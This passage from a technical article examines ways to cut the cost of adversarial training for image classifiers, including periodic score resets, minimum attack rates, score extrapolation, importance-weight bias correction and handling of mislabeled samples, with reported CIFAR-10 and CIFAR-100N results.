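Attacking every sample at regular intervals catches later changes if the scores respond strongly enough. In the example above, one successful attack raised the score only from 0.05 to 0.145. A periodic reset avoids this by first returning all scores to the attack's current success rate, much as ATTA regularly discards its stored perturbations. If that rate is 0.5, one successful attack raises a sample's score to 0.55, and the code resumes regular attacks on it. But the reset also erases the information from earlier attacks on every other sample. For a while, a single chance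 outcome determines whether a borderline sample's score is above or below 0.5.

In this calculation, a minimum attack rate takes as much computation as a full attack every tenth epoch, but it spreads the work evenly and keeps the history. BulletTrain indirectly supports a minimum effort, because robust accuracy fell by over four points when Hua and colleagues reduced the attack on supposedly robust samples from two steps to none.

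The scores of rarely attacked samples should also give each new result more weight, because more can change between attacks. In Muth's random-walk model, a drift-to-noise ratio of 0.01 per epoch becomes 0.1 when attacks are ten epochs apart, and the best β falls from 0.905 to 0.73. With this lower β, the sample in the example would pass 0.5 after three attacks, at epoch 40 instead of epoch 80. This adjustment takes no extra computation, but the code has to store when it last attacked each sample.

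Lowering β after a drop in the learning rate also requires no extra computation, but it makes the scores noisier. Changing β from 0.9 to 0.5 eventually raises their variance more than sixfold. A lower β also helps only with samples that the code attacks in the epochs after the drop. Attacking all samples for three epochs after each of two drops would add 0.3 passes per sample.

A check like BulletTrain's runs the current model on unaltered samples and flags those it now gets wrong or nearly wrong. This takes about a third of the computation of a full forward and backward pass, based on Jiang and colleagues' estimate that the backward pass takes roughly twice the work of the forward pass. But the check misses samples that lose their robustness while their clean predictions remain correct. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found such cases among test samples during robust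 overfitting, and clean accuracy even rose during the collapse that Pan recorded. The check can therefore supplement occasional full attacks but can't replace them.

A ten-epoch warm-up, a 10% minimum attack rate and a forward-pass check together would reduce the speed-up from 1.83 to about 1.5.

### Estimating scores from similar samples

Another way to reduce the work is to score some of the samples and predict the scores of the others. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a random subset and scores each sample in the subset by how much the predicted probability of its correct class fluctuates during training. Each remaining sample gets a weighted average of the scores of its nearest neighbors, which are the scored samples with the most similar representations in the model.

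They used the scores to remove a quarter of CIFAR-10 before adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 47.95% with random removal, 50.39% with predicted scores and 52.26% with scores calculated for every sample. The predicted scores kept more than half of the benefit, although their correlation with the calculated scores was only 0.54. In a second experiment, they removed half of two million synthetic images, using scores from an ordinary CIFAR-10 training run. Robust accuracy was 63.56%, compared with 63.13% for random removal, but clean accuracy was 0.36 points lower. They did not report the spread between runs, so such small differences are weak evidence.

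The code could similarly update a skipped sample's score from recent attacks on its neighbors, so the score could rise without an attack on the sample itself. Schmidt and colleagues didn't test this method, and it would probably fail for unusual samples. On ImageNet, the largest prediction errors often occurred for images with odd backgrounds, several objects or poor quality.

### Bias from unequal sampling

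Even accurate scores change what the model learns if they determine how often it trains on each sample. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for sample i and $p_i$ the probability of drawing that sample. The average update is then $\sum_i p_i g_i$ instead of the ordinary average over all n samples. Multiplying each drawn gradient by $1/(n p_i)$ corrects this:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\cdot\frac{1}{n\,p_i}\,g_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i$$

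Here is an invented example with three samples, with gradients simplified to single numbers:

| Sample | Gradient | Probability | Weight 1/(3p) | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.00 |

The ordinary average gradient is 3. Without the weights, the expected gradient is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.8, because the code draws C too often. With the weights, it is 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.3 × 2.22 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The variance is 1.04, compared with 4.67 for equal probabilities, because large gradients get small weights.

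An outdated score removes this second advantage. Suppose C's outdated low score gives it a probability of only 0.02, while A and B have 0.49 each. The expected gradient is still 3, but C's weight is now 16.7 and its weighted gradient is 100, which raises the variance to 192. If C's probability were zero, no weight could correct the bias. A minimum attack rate prevents this and also limits how large the weights can become.

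The correction applies when the code chooses which samples to train on. If the code instead skips the attack on some samples and trains on them unaltered, it would have to leave those samples out of the update and give the attacked samples larger weights to recover the average adversarial gradient.

Methods designed to emphasize vulnerable samples leave out the correction because it would cancel the emphasis. In the example, C contributes 3.0 of the expected 3.8 (79%) without the weights and 2.0 of 3.0 (67%) with them, the same share as in ordinary training. The correction suits schemes meant only to save computation. GAIRAT and MAIL are instead designed to change the training objective, and Selective-Backprop is designed to favor samples with high losses.

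*OrderDP* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the bias in place but identifies exactly which objective it creates. The method, developed for ordinary training, draws a random pool of candidates and trains on those with the highest stored losses. The resulting gradient is a biased estimate of the ordinary loss's gradient, but an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a substitute loss that gives more weight to high-loss samples.

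OrderDP also updates the stored loss only for the samples it selects, so it has the same feedback loop as a scheme that skips attacks. Jin and colleagues write that the random draw gives every sample a chance of selection, but their formula doesn't support this. By default, the pool contains half of the data and the code selects 60% of the pool, which is 15,000 of 25,000 candidates on CIFAR-10. At least 15,000 candidates then rank above any sample whose loss is among the lowest 10,000 in the data set, so the code can't select that sample until the losses of other samples fall below its own outdated loss.

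This did little harm in their experiments. ResNet-18 reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when OrderDP skipped 70% of the data, compared with 93.0% for random selection and 95.6% for training on all the data. InfoBatch, which skips some low-loss samples and scales up the gradients of the others, reached 94.5%, but Jin and colleagues removed the annealing stage that it normally includes to stabilize training. None of these experiments measured robustness to attacks.

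### Mislabeled samples

Refreshing a score doesn't help if the score is accurate but is a poor guide to the sample's importance. Attacks on a mislabeled image succeed in almost every epoch until the model memorizes the wrong label, so the image keeps a high score and training emphasizes it too much. Rankings by loss have the same weakness. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly changed, Selective-Backprop fitted the wrong labels and ended with a higher test error than ordinary training, although changing 1% or 10% did little harm.

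*Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignPrune, a method that scores training samples by how their loss changes over time. It stores each sample's losses from the last few epochs and calculates their correlation with the average loss on a small set of correctly labeled validation images. Losses on correctly labeled training samples usually fall along with the validation loss, while those on mislabeled samples change more erratically. The code keeps the samples with the highest correlations.

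In ordinary training on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with real labeling errors, AlignPrune raised the accuracy of the pruning method InfoBatch from 56.1% to 59.4% at a pruning rate of about 30%. Training on all the data gave 56.1%. At a 50% rate, AlignPrune raised InfoBatch's accuracy from 56.0% to 60.7%. It added less than one point to another pruning method, SeTa, at either rate. With correct labels, it improved InfoBatch by only 0.3 points at the 30% rate.

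An adversarial version of this method would give wrong results during robust overfitting, when the adversarial loss on validation images rises while the loss on training samples keeps falling. The correlation would turn negative even for correctly labeled samples, so the method would flag them as mislabeled. The experimenter would have to stop training before the overfitting begins or compare each sample with a trusted part of the training set instead of the validation images.
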